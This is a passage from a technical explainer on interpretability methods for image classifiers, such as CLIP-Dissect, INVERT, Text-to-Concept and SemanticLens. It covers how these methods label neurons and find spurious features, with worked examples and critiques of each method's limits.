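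Although these probabilities are very close to 1, including them changes the scores considerably. With 20,000 words to choose from, even a suitable word may get a very small probability. If p(t_m | x_i) is 0.0001, the image adds −9.2 to the WPMI sum. In SoftWPMI it adds about −6.2 if it is the top image and −3.5 if it is the 100th, and these values would hardly be lower if p(t_m | x_i) were zero. A concept can therefore get the highest score without fitting every image, and the highest-ranked images matter most. This makes the labels less sensitive to a few odd images, but it also makes it easier to name a polysemantic component after only one of its themes.

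SoftWPMI gave the best labels overall in Oikarinen and Weng's tests, became the default, and is still in use. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how interpretable neurons are by averaging each neuron's highest similarity over all neurons. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) follows the same three steps for mammograms, with a reference model trained on mammograms.

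A label can be right even when no probing image shows the concept. CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled the output neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no birds. The images that activated these neurons most showed dolphins and dinosaurs, but they were apparently also the most heron-like images by CLIP's scores. Someone checking the labels against these images would have rejected them.

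### INVERT

The columns of P can also come from sources other than CLIP. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) object that using a model as the explainer introduces something else that needs explaining. Their method, INVERT, instead uses human labels that mark each concept as present or absent in each image. Unlike Network Dissection, it doesn't need the concepts to be outlined in the images.

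INVERT asks how well the component's activation separates images with the concept from images without it. If f(x) is the activation for image x, the score is

AUC(f, c) = (number of pairs with f(x) < f(y)) / (number of all pairs)

where each pair consists of an image x without concept c and an image y with it. A score of 1 means that every image with the concept activates the component more than every image without it, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

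In the zebra example, the label "zebra" applies to the first two images. All four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 1. But a label "plain" that applied only to the first image would also get 1, since 4 is greater than 3, 0 and 0. The AUC does not penalise a concept for leaving out images that activate the component. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this by deleting half of a concept's correct labels at random, which should lower the score under any sound measure. For rare concepts, INVERT's score barely changed. They also ran the opposite test, adding wrong labels at random, which WPMI passed with some settings and failed with others.

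Bykov and colleagues noticed the preference for narrow concepts too, and let users set a minimum share of images a concept must cover. INVERT also combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT, building each formula step by step and keeping only the best few candidates at each length. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, it found "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3 per cent of the images. With a higher minimum share, it found "public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car", which covered 1.6 per cent but had an AUC of only 0.82.

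The Mann–Whitney U test, a standard significance test for the AUC, checks whether activations with and without the concept differ by more than chance. It can expose a poor label, but passing it is weaker evidence for a label picked from many candidates. Bykov and colleagues chose from 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories. If none of them were related to a component, about 74 would still pass at the usual 5 per cent level.

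### Linear Explanations

SoftWPMI uses 100 images per component, so by default CLIP-Dissect leaves out most of the activation pattern. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this omits. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top half of the images accounted for 77 per cent.

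Linear Explanations therefore tries to predict the activation on every image, as a weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = Σ_i w_i p(c_i | x)

The formula 4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44 predicts the activation of one ResNet-50 neuron, which CLIP-Dissect labels "lobster". If a photograph has a probability of 0.9 for "wind instrument" and zero for the other two concepts, the predicted activation is 3.47 · 0.9 + 0.44 ≈ 3.56. Another neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals, so methods that look only at the images that activate it most miss its response to those animals.

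The probabilities can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that learned to judge each image–text pair separately. In WPMI the concepts compete, so a photograph of a dog in snow can't have a probability near 1 for both "dog" and "snow". With SigLIP it can:

p(c | x) = σ(a (E_T(c) · E_I(x) + b))

Here E_T and E_I are the text and image encoders, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng fitted a and b to ImageNet's labels so that the results would resemble human judgements.

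The method first finds the weights by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A second search then builds a shorter explanation. In each round, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that most raises the correlation on held-out images, provided the gain exceeds 0.02. The search stops at ten concepts or when no candidate meets that threshold. Explanations averaged 4.7 concepts for the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-50 and 1.8 for a layer of a vision transformer.

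A weighted sum could also describe the component from *What is Missing?* that responds to grass unless there is a cow, by giving "cow" a negative weight. But the search starts from the highest weights, so it is unlikely to reach the negative ones.

### Activation patterns and embedded examples

Methods that use the whole activation pattern have an advantage over embedded examples when two things often occur together, such as cats and cartons. A method that uses embedded examples may label Bouanani and colleagues' carton neuron "cat". Linear Explanations also uses images of cats without cartons, such as cats on sofas, and gives "cat" a lower weight if those images don't activate the neuron. This only works if the probing dataset contains such images. SoftWPMI would gain little from them because they would not be among the top 100 images.

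When two features always occur together, one activation value per image is not enough to tell which feature a neuron detects. Suppose Dreyer and colleagues' eye neuron and nose neuron rank the probing images in the same order, with clear faces at the top. SoftWPMI and INVERT use only this order from the activations, so each method must give both neurons the same label. Linear Explanations would give them different formulas only if their activations differed by more than a constant factor and an offset. More images of whole faces would not help, but SemanticLens can separate the two neurons by cropping the images.

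Oikarinen and Weng found similar errors in the first layer of a ResNet-152. CLIP-Dissect labelled a neuron that probably detects blue as "underwater" and one that probably detects stripes as "zebra". It completely missed that a third neuron responded to white backgrounds. Human annotators also labelled the first neuron "underwater", so the errors can't be attributed entirely to the method.

Ignoring location may also make labels less stable. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) resampled a probing dataset 100 times with replacement and labelled each neuron once per sample. They then kept each neuron's most frequent labels until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more than Network Dissection's and were more abstract, with words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan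 and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses location. A long list of candidate words with similar meanings could also make labels vary, and their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Some later methods again use where in the image a neuron responds. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) masks images to highlight the regions that matter to a neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sorts a neuron's most activating image patches into clusters and gives each cluster the concept with the highest average CLIP similarity. This is close to SemanticLens's approach of embedding examples, but a component that responds to dogs and lorries could get both labels, where SemanticLens might average them into "toy".

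*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) also matches activations to concepts, but pixel by pixel. The user lists some concepts, and a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary phrases assigns each pixel of the probing images to one of them. The method divides the neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, it looks for the formula of up to three concepts, such as "(cat OR dog) AND brown", whose region overlaps most with the pixels where the activation falls in that range. With "eye" and "nose" on the list, the method could tell the two face neurons apart, as long as the segmentation model outlines both features correctly.

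*LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and refine labels over several rounds, still pools each grid of activations into one number per image.

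## Can a network's whole representation be translated into the reference space?

SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect explain a network one component at a time. Text-to-Concept instead treats all of a layer's activations as one vector and learns to translate that vector into CLIP's space. Researchers can then compare any vector from the layer with any phrase, whether the vector comes from a photograph or the network's own weights.

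### Fitting the translator

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran ImageNet's training images through a classifier and through CLIP's image encoder. This gives two vectors for each image x: f(x), from the classifier's last layer before the class scores, and z(x), from CLIP. The translator consists of the matrix W and the offset b that minimise the average squared error over the N images:

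(1/N) Σ_x ‖W f(x) + b − z(x)‖²

This is ordinary linear regression, with one regression for each entry of CLIP's vector. It needs no labels or captions. The cosine similarity between W f(x) + b and CLIP's embedding of "red food" measures how strongly a photograph x matches the phrase.

A map of this form is called *affine*. It can do little more than rotate, stretch, flatten and shift a space. Moayeri and colleagues used only affine maps because they wanted the translated vector to keep the meaning of the original. A translator with several layers could compute new features from f(x), which would make it hard to tell whether a concept came from the classifier or the translator.

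### How well translated features work

One test of a translator is whether another model can use its output. Suppose model B classifies 75 per cent of test images correctly from its own features, and 60 per cent when its classification head receives features translated from model A. The *retained accuracy* is 60/75, or 0.8. Moayeri and colleagues tested pairs of models from a set of 27 and found that affine maps generally worked well, even between convolutional networks and transformers. The maps often explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the target model's features. Some heads were more accurate with features translated from supervised vision transformers than with their own model's features, so retained accuracy depends on how good the source's features are as well as how similar the two spaces are.

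The translator also lets an ordinary classifier accept new categories by name, as CLIP does. Transformers trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85 per cent accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories. Most models did better than CLIP at naming colours, but the test had only eleven images, one plain patch per colour, so a single mistake lowers accuracy by nine percentage points. On handwritten digits, most models were barely better than chance. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned what distinguishes one digit from another, since ImageNet hardly requires it. Alternatively, the features may separate digits, but the translator, trained on ImageNet photographs, may not have learned to preserve the difference.

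A third test used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with labels for 28 attributes such as colours and body parts. Moayeri and colleagues built a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that uses only named concepts to make its decision. They translated a ResNet-50's features, computed their similarity with each of the 28 attribute names, and trained a linear layer to predict the class from these 28 numbers. The model reached 93.8 per cent accuracy, close to the 94.5 per cent of a linear classifier that used the true attribute labels.

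This accuracy is weak evidence that the 28 numbers measure the attributes they are named after, because the final layer could classify images just as well with a "horns" score that actually measured how deer-like an animal is. The attribute labels allow a more direct check. The similarities separated images with an attribute from images without it with an average AUC of 0.8, and they were best for parts and worst for colours. But the deer score would also do well on this check if most of the horned animals in the dataset were deer. The explanations also describe the new classifier, not the original ResNet-50. When the bottleneck model mistook a truck under a blue sky for a ship, "blue" contributed most to the mistake, but the ResNet-50's own head may not have relied on blue at all.

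### Decoding the class vectors

A classifier's head stores one weight vector per class, and a class's score is the dot product of this vector with the image's features, plus an offset. Moayeri and colleagues rescaled the class vectors of three ImageNet models to a size similar to that of image features, then translated them as if they were image features. They then had GPT-2, a language model, add one word to the phrase "Image of a", guided by the translated vector. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each word with a collage of images from the class.

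The workers judged 93.9 per cent of the words relevant to the images, but this includes words for anything common in the pictures. They judged that the word described the main object in only 67.1 per cent of their answers, and a similar object in another 16 per cent. Two workers who saw the same word chose the same answer, out of four options, 54 per cent of the time. Moayeri and colleagues point out that relevant words for other things in the pictures may reveal spurious features, as when one model's vector for "water tower" became "freeway". But the association with freeways could come from the classifier, the translator or GPT-2, and asking people whether the word fits the pictures can't show which.

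### Translating between spaces of different sizes

CLIP's embeddings have 512 entries in the version that Moayeri and colleagues used, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048. An affine map from CLIP's space to the ResNet's can therefore reach at most a flat 512-dimensional slice of the ResNet's space. For example, suppose the target vectors are the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the source contains only the first coordinate. The best affine map gives (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and loses half of the variance.

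How much this matters depends on how far the real vectors lie from the slice. Moayeri and colleagues found that retained accuracy was not high when they translated from CLIP to other models. They also found that moving CLIP's text embeddings into the classifier's space worked less well than moving the classifier's features into CLIP's. Some transformers' vectors have fewer entries than CLIP's, so the same difficulty arises when translating them into CLIP's space.

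Mapping a large space to a smaller one makes the regression easier but discards information. A matrix that maps 2,048 dimensions to 512 must send at least 1,536 independent directions to zero. If a ResNet-50's 1,000-class head sends only 1,048 to zero, the minimum possible, then the translation discards at least 488 independent directions that affect the class scores. Those directions may carry little of the variation between real images, but the regression objective doesn't guarantee this because it doesn't include the class scores.

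### A perfect fit that misses the reason

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs has only two features. The first, f₁, is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The second, f₂, is 1 if the photograph contains a faint pixel pattern left by one camera, and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier predicts "dog" when f₁ + 2f₂ is positive. CLIP's vector is (1, 0) for dogs and (−1, 0) for cats, with or without the pattern. In the training images, the pattern is equally common among cats and dogs, so the regression gives f₂ a weight of zero, and the translation of (f₁, f₂) is (f₁, 0):

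| Photograph | Features | Score | Prediction | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with the pattern | (1, 1) | 3 | dog | (1, 0) |
| Dog without it | (1, −1) | −1 | cat | (1, 0) |
| Cat with the pattern | (−1, 1) | 1 | dog | (−1, 0) |
| Cat without it | (−1, −1) | −3 | cat | (−1, 0) |

The translation matches CLIP's vectors with zero squared error, but every explanation omits the pattern that decides all four predictions. A cat with the pattern translates to "cat", so the translation can't explain why the classifier called it a dog.

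Changing only the head can produce the opposite error. If the score were 2f₂, the classifier would ignore the animal completely, but the translator would not change and would still report "dog" or "cat".

Even an affine translator can add a concept that the features don't contain. Suppose that CLIP's second coordinate stands for snow, and that all the training photographs of dogs show snow while none of the photographs of cats do. CLIP's vectors are then (1, 1) for dogs and (−1, −1) for cats. Because dogs and snow always appear together in training, the translator learns to output (f₁, f₁). Given a dog on a sofa, it outputs (1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.71 with "snow", even though the classifier has no feature for snow.

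A close fit on the training images therefore shows that CLIP's vectors can be predicted from the network's features, but not that the network represents each concept separately or uses it in its decision.

### Content that the head ignores

*Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi et al., 2026) measures how much translated content has no effect on the class scores. The *null space* of the head's weight matrix H is the set of all directions n with Hn = 0. SING removes the part of f that lies in this null space, which leaves every class score unchanged, and translates f before and after the removal. The *image score* is the angle between the two translations. The *attribute score* is the change in the translation's angle to a phrase such as "an image of a jellyfish". Any difference between the translations comes from content that the head can't use.

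For DinoViT, a vision transformer with self-supervised pretraining, removing the null space typically changed the angle to the correct class name by less than one degree. The changes were larger and more variable for a ResNet-50, which suggests that some class information lies in the null space, which its head ignores. Yadid and colleagues also describe how to move a feature vector within the null space towards a chosen phrase, which changes its translation but not its class scores.

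The comparison between the models is less clear because their null spaces differ in size. DinoViT's last layer has 1,024 entries, so a full-rank head for 1,000 classes has only 24 null directions, against 1,048 for the ResNet-50. Removing 24 directions would normally change less than removing about half the space. Yadid and colleagues also compared the models by the ratio of image score to attribute score, which partly accounts for this, and DinoViT had the highest ratio of the five models they tested. The ranking stayed the same when they replaced CLIP with EVA02, another vision-language model.

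SING can find content that appears in the translation but doesn't affect the head's output. It can't find the camera pattern, which affects the output but is lost in translation. One way to test for such a loss is to predict the class scores from the translated features. In the cat-and-dog example, any linear prediction from the translation would miss the 2f₂ term entirely. As a related check, *Make it SING* trained new heads on features before and after translation and found a correlation of 0.972 between their accuracies across models. But this correlation can be high even if translation loses a lot of information. For example, accuracies of 80, 75 and 70 per cent before translation would correlate perfectly with accuracies of 60, 55 and 50 per cent after it.

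Moayeri and colleagues suggest fitting W so that multiplying its output by the embeddings of the class names reproduces the head's class scores. This would keep the camera pattern, but similarity with "dog" would have to rise with f₂ to reproduce the scores, so the pattern would wrongly appear in the explanation as evidence of a dog.

### Translating only what drives the prediction

Text-to-Concept translates everything in the feature vector. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) object that the result describes what is visible in the image, which may not be what the classifier relied on. For a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", Text-to-Concept returned "cushions". Their method, TEXTER, first scores each neuron's contribution to the predicted class using *integrated gradients*, which add up the neuron's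 effect on the class score as the features grow from zero to their actual values. TEXTER then generates an artificial image that activates the six highest-scoring neurons as strongly as possible, runs this image through the classifier, and translates the resulting features with the same kind of affine map. For the cat photograph, TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

TEXTER's explanation is a claim about what the most influential neurons respond to. For transformers, the method worked only with SAE latents in place of neurons. One vision transformer recognised the original class in 99 per cent of the artificial images made from latents, but in only 11 per cent of those made from neurons. Even a recognisable image may show the wrong cue because, like a component's top examples, it shows what activates the neurons most, not necessarily what activated them in the photograph.

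Yamauchi and colleagues found that TEXTER's phrases matched the artificial images better than Text-to-Concept's did, while Text-to-Concept's matched the original photographs better. Each method did better on the measure it was designed for. A more independent test used a segmentation model to find the region each phrase describes, then measured how the class score changed as that region was deleted. For a ResNet-50, TEXTER did slightly better, with an average remaining score of 0.280, compared with 0.308 for Text-to-Concept and 0.300 for randomly chosen phrases (lower is better).

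The random phrases do so well partly because they come from the same list of 130 candidates. A language model wrote 100 of these from the name of the predicted class, and a vision-language model wrote the other 30 from the class name and the photograph. Almost any phrase on the list will sound reasonable, and a cue that neither model included, such as the camera pattern, can't be chosen.

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) raises the same objection to translating whole feature vectors and measures influence on the prediction directly in the classifier's representations.

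### Erasing concepts and translating back

Canizales and colleagues test whether a prediction depends on a concept by removing the concept. They translate the features to CLIP's space, erase one or more concepts there, return the result to the classifier's space with a second affine map, and run the head again. If z is the translated vector and c is the vector of the only concept in the vocabulary, scaled to length 1, erasure gives

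z − (z · c) c

which has zero similarity with c. With many overlapping concepts, a longer formula sets the chosen scores to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

An *abductive* explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all other concepts in the vocabulary are erased. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. A *contrastive* explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped from them without losing this property. Both kinds of explanation are stronger claims than those in Text-to-Concept, because they describe how erasing concepts would affect the prediction.

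Strictly, an abductive explanation should hold no matter which other concepts are present, but 150 to 300 concepts have too many combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction. When they tested this by restoring up to ten random concepts at a time, the prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 per cent of checks, depending on the model and the kind of image. So "harbour" may be enough for the prediction on its own but not when another concept is restored. Contrastive explanations don't rely on this assumption.

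Both kinds rely on the two maps, and Canizales and colleagues checked these by sending features to CLIP's space and back. They measured the strength of a concept with a linear model trained on the classifier's own features, where a value near 1 means that the concept is present and a value near 0 means that it is absent. These are the results for VGG19 on one set of images:

| | "wings" | "horns" |
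|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Translated and returned, nothing erased | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Returned after erasing "wings" | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Returned after erasing "horns" | 0.34 | 0.28 |

For VGG19, mapping the representation into CLIP's space and back, without erasing anything, strengthened "wings" and cut the strength of "horns" by more than half. Erasing "horns" lowered its strength by only another 0.16, and erasing "wings" left it far above its original value. The round trip changed ResNet18's representation much less, with "wings" rising from 0.11 to 0.18 and "horns" falling from 0.77 to 0.65. Canizales and colleagues attribute the difference to compression, because VGG19's layer has 4,096 entries and CLIP's space has only 512. VGG19 also had the least plausible explanations, and they suspect this is due more to the maps between the two spaces than to the classifier.

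As a safeguard, the experiment used only images whose prediction stayed the same when all concepts were kept. But a prediction can stay the same with a much smaller margin, and erasing an unimportant concept might then be enough to change it. The results also depend on how the return map is computed. When it was computed by inverting the first map instead of being trained on images, erasing "wheels" raised the strength of "wheels" from 0.9 to 10.6.

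### Can a flexible translator supply the structure itself?

A nonlinear translator might lose less, but it can also compute things that the studied network doesn't. For the four pairs of f₁ and f₂ in the cat-and-dog example, suppose that one of CLIP's coordinates is the product f₁f₂, which is 1 when the two features are equal and −1 when they differ. The best affine translator gives both features a weight of zero and fails completely, while a small neural network can fit the product exactly. The classifier's head is linear and can't use the product, so a concept read from this coordinate would come from the translator's computation rather than the classifier's. If every image has a distinct feature vector, a sufficiently flexible translator could reproduce CLIP's embedding of each image without relying on how the classifier organises its features.

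*Make it SING* compared an affine translator with three nonlinear ones on 2,000 images. The affine translator's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.895 with CLIP's true embeddings, and the nonlinear translators' outputs had averages between 0.902 and 0.905. Because the nonlinear translators were only slightly more accurate, there is little reason to accept the risk of using one.

The value of 0.895 is hard to judge without a baseline. A translator that ignores the studied network and always outputs CLIP's average image embedding would score √0.5, or about 0.71, if the embeddings have length 1 and two random photographs have an average similarity of 0.5. The share of variance explained is a better measure, because this constant translator would get zero.

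The training objective can also affect the result, even when the translator stays affine. Moayeri and colleagues trained a second translator to classify ImageNet images correctly instead of imitating CLIP's image embeddings. Using the same frozen features, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate on tasks related to ImageNet and 11 points less accurate on unrelated ones. These accuracies therefore depend on both the network and the translator.

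Retraining the translator on an untrained copy of the network with random weights would help separate the two. If the translator could read "horns" from the copy almost as well as from the original, the result would be little evidence of what the original had learned in training. Another control would compare edited pairs of photographs, such as the same dog in snow and on a sofa. A translator that had only learned to associate dogs with snow would give both photographs a high "snow" score.

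Neither control shows whether the classifier uses the concept. To test this, one can change the features along the direction that the translator maps to "snow" and compare the effect on the class scores with that of random changes of the same size. *Make it SING* made this comparison for null directions and found that changes along them left the scores almost unchanged, while random changes of the same size had a noticeable effect. If changes along the "snow" direction also left the scores almost unchanged, the head would not be using that direction, however well "snow" could be read from the features.

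## What can be asked of a network once its components are in the shared space?

Once every component has a semantic embedding, a researcher can query the whole network at once. Dreyer and colleagues did this mainly with ResNet50v2, a more extensively trained version of the ResNet-50 image classifier, using Mobile-CLIP as the reference model. They also ran CRP from a class score back to the components to estimate each one's *relevance*, or how much it contributed to a prediction.

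### Searching for a concept

For the query "person", the two best matches in the ResNet50v2 were a neuron that responds to hijabs and one that responds to dark skin. Having separate neurons for people who look different doesn't necessarily make a classifier unfair, but the dark-skin neuron also contributed to the class "steel drum", so the classifier may recognise the drum partly by the people who play it. The query "watermark" returned neurons that respond to watermarks and other text printed over photographs. Researchers had found such neurons before, but more or less by chance.

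A search ranks components by similarity, so it always returns a best match. When Dreyer and colleagues searched for "Hamburg", the best matches were neurons for harbours and ships, which they describe as an abstract representation of the city. A simpler explanation is that Mobile-CLIP associates Hamburg with its harbour, in which case "Rotterdam" might return the same neurons. One could check this by searching for "harbour" to see whether those neurons score higher. Other queries gave more specific results. "Dog snout" and "cat snout" returned different neurons, and "bioluminescence" returned neurons for glowing organisms.

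When a pattern is easier to show than to name, users of the SemanticLens library can search with an image instead.

The project page for Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* gives the example of using the search function to check whether a network has learned that a blue-whitish veil is associated with melanoma. A search can find a component that responds to the veil, but it doesn't use relevance, which is needed to determine whether the network associates the veil with melanoma.

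### Describing what a network has learned

To get an overview of a network, Dreyer and colleagues labelled its neurons from a list of several hundred concepts, grouped into categories such as colours, textures, animals and objects. In the last layer of the ResNet50v2, the most common labels were "dog" (146 of the 2,048 neurons), "insect" (34), "food" (32) and "bird" (31). The number of dog neurons is unsurprising, since about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Colour and texture labels were more common in the early layers, and animal and object labels in the later ones.

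They also mapped the embeddings with UMAP, a method that places vectors on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. On the map of an ordinary ResNet-50, neurons for Chinese text, a known spurious feature in ImageNet, formed a cluster far from the rest. A person looking at the map can notice an isolated cluster like this without having thought to search for it.

Labelling can also reveal concepts that no component matches. For the class "Ox", Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and suggested that more training images of these breeds might improve the network. The evidence for this gap is weak, because each neuron received only its best-matching label. The candidate labels also included "brown", "short fur" and "face", so a neuron that responded to Herefords could have received one of those instead. The network might also recognise a Hereford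 by combining a neuron for brown coats with one for white faces. Testing the classifier on photographs of Herefords would show more directly whether it recognises them.

The reverse case is a component that matches no concept on the list. Some neurons that contributed to "Ox" were no closer to any of the listed phrases than to the empty prompt. When Dreyer and colleagues looked at their top images, they found that one neuron responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks. All three occur in ImageNet's photographs of oxen, for example where a farmer is ploughing a field. The same neurons also contributed to other classes:

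| Neuron responds to | Other classes it contributes to |
|---|---|
| Indian people | butcher shop, scale, rickshaw |
| Palm trees | thatch, bell cote, swimming trunks |
| Watermarks | Lakeland terrier, bulletproof vest, safe |

Mobile-CLIP could have named these neurons if the list had contained suitable phrases. A person had to identify what was missing from the list, but only for the few relevant neurons that had no label.

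CRP can also trace relevance from one layer to the layer below. Dreyer and colleagues grouped the neurons for "Ox" by label and drew a graph of how much each group depended on the groups beneath it. "Wheel" was among the relevant concepts, presumably because of ox carts. A neuron labelled "long fur" depended on "grass" in the layer below, which suggests that it responds to long-haired animals on grass, although its label mentions only the fur.

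### Comparing two networks

Let V_M and V_N be the sets of semantic embeddings for two networks, M and N. SemanticLens measures how well N covers the concepts in M by finding the closest component in N for each component in M, then averaging the similarities:

S(M → N) = (1/|V_M|) Σ_{ϑ ∈ V_M} max_{ϑ′ ∈ V_N} cos(ϑ, ϑ′)

Suppose M has a dog component at (1, 0) and a lorry component at (0, 1), while N has only a dog component at (1, 0). M's dog component has a perfect match in N, but its lorry component has a similarity of 0 with its best match, so S(M → N) is 0.5. N's only component has a perfect match in M, so S(N → M) is 1. The measure is asymmetric because one network can contain all of another's concepts as well as others.

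Several components in one network may match the same component in the other. If M had a hundred identical dog components and N had one, the score would be 1 in both directions. The score therefore measures whether a concept is present in the other network, not how many components represent it.

Dreyer and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50, using DINOv2 as the reference model. The original ResNet-50, trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), had low similarity with the others, which were trained for 300 or 600. ResNet50v2, one of the two trained for 600 epochs, had the highest similarity overall. ResNets of similar size also tended to be more alike. For example, ResNet-101 was closer to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-34.

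Part of the size effect may come from the formula. The last layer has 2,048 channels in a ResNet-50 and 512 in a ResNet-34, so a component from the ResNet-101 has four times as many possible matches in the ResNet-50 as in the ResNet-34. The maximum over a larger set tends to be higher, even if the extra components are unrelated to the one being matched. Drawing 512 channels at random from the ResNet-50 before comparing would remove this advantage.

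The individual matches are more informative than the average. Both the ResNet50 and the ResNet50v2 had neurons for birds, but they represented the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat, differently. The ResNet50 had a neuron for mop-like textures that contributed to both "Komondor" and "mop", whereas the ResNet50v2 had a neuron specific to the dog. Another ResNet50 neuron responded to a spotted texture and contributed to both "burrito" and "German shorthaired pointer". Dreyer and colleagues conclude that longer training produced more class-specific components. The two networks' training recipes also differed in other ways, so the number of epochs may not fully explain the result.

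### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

Three further scores estimate how easily a person could understand a network's components. In user studies, Dreyer and colleagues found that scores of this kind correlated with people's judgements. The first, *clarity*, is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a component's crops. If v_1 to v_n are the crops' embeddings, then

clarity = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(v_i, v_j)

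Low clarity means the crops have little in common in the reference model's space. The component may respond to several things, or to something abstract, or the crops may contain too much background.

*Polysemanticity* is meant to pick out components that respond to several things. A clustering algorithm divides the crops into two groups, and the system adds up the vectors in each group to get g_1 and g_2. The score is

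polysemanticity = 1 − cos(g_1, g_2)

For an example, take a dog component like the one used earlier to explain averaging, but with less background in the crops. Two crops show dogs outdoors, at (12, 0, 5), and two show dogs indoors, at (12, 0, −5). All four vectors have length 13. The two pairs of crops with the same setting have a similarity of 1, and the four mixed pairs have a similarity of (144 − 25)/169 ≈ 0.70. Clarity is (2 · 1 + 4 · 0.70)/6 ≈ 0.80. Now take a component that responds to dogs and lorries, with one dog and one lorry in each setting. The lorries are at (0, 12, 5) and (0, 12, −5). The scores are:

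| | Clarity | Groups found | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs only | 0.80 | outdoors, indoors | 0.30 |
| Dogs and lorries | 0.23 | dogs, lorries | 1.00 |

The dog component's polysemanticity score isn't zero, because the algorithm always makes two groups and splits the crops by setting when they share one theme. A single score is therefore hard to interpret. Most of the networks that Dreyer and colleagues trained averaged between 0.8 and 0.95, but this doesn't mean that nearly every component was polysemantic. The score is more useful for comparing components or networks under the same reference model.

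*Redundancy* applies to a set of m components. It is the average similarity between each component and its nearest neighbour in the set:

redundancy = (1/m) Σ_k max_{j≠k} cos(ϑ_k, ϑ_j)

With two dog components at (1, 0, 0) and the dog-and-lorry component at (1, 1, 0), the nearest-neighbour similarities are 1, 1 and 0.71, and the redundancy is 0.90.

Researchers can use these scores to compare ways of training a network without asking people to rate its components each time. Dreyer and colleagues trained four networks on a small subset of ImageNet, with and without a penalty on the size of activations in the second-to-last layer. This penalty is similar to the one used for sparse autoencoders.

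| | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.92 → 0.67 | 0.84 → 0.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.71 |
| VGG-13 | 0.42 → 0.52 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 0.36 → 0.48 | 0.85 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

The penalty made components clearer in all four networks, but it barely changed polysemanticity in two of them and raised redundancy in one. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, increased clarity and redundancy in the VGG networks and had little effect on the ResNets. The effect of longer training is unclear. The ResNet50v2 had clearer components than the ResNet50, but when Dreyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on the small subset for 400 epochs, its clarity fell slightly, from 0.457 to 0.433.

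The redundancy score measures how similar components' meanings are in the reference model's space. Components with similar meanings may still have different functions in the studied network, so a high score doesn't establish that some can be removed without loss. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped boarfish. The reference model may place two such neurons close together because both respond to stripes. If one raises the score for "zebra" and the other raises the score for the fish, a network that has to tell these animals apart needs both. One could test whether two components are functionally redundant by switching off each in turn and then both together. If each can make up for the loss of the other, the predictions should change much only when both are off.

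### Auditing the class "Ox"

An audit checks whether the components behind a decision are ones that ought to influence it. The auditor writes one list of valid concepts for a class and one list of spurious concepts. With a_k(t) for the score that SemanticLens also uses for searching and labelling, the component's two alignment scores are

a_valid(k) = max_{t ∈ valid} a_k(t)

a_spur(k) = max_{t ∈ spurious} a_k(t)

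Ideally, every relevant component has a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. A highly relevant component with a high spurious score is a warning sign, and a person needs to inspect any component that matches neither list.

For "Ox", the valid list included "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "large muscular body". The spurious list included "cart", "savanna" and the three concepts found by inspecting the unlabelled neurons: "Indian person", "palm tree" and "copyright watermark". Dreyer and colleagues then scored the neurons in the ResNet50v2's last layer whose relevance to "Ox" reached 2.8 per cent on at least one test image. Some matched valid concepts such as horns and short, rough fur, while others matched carts, palm trees, Indian people and watermarks.

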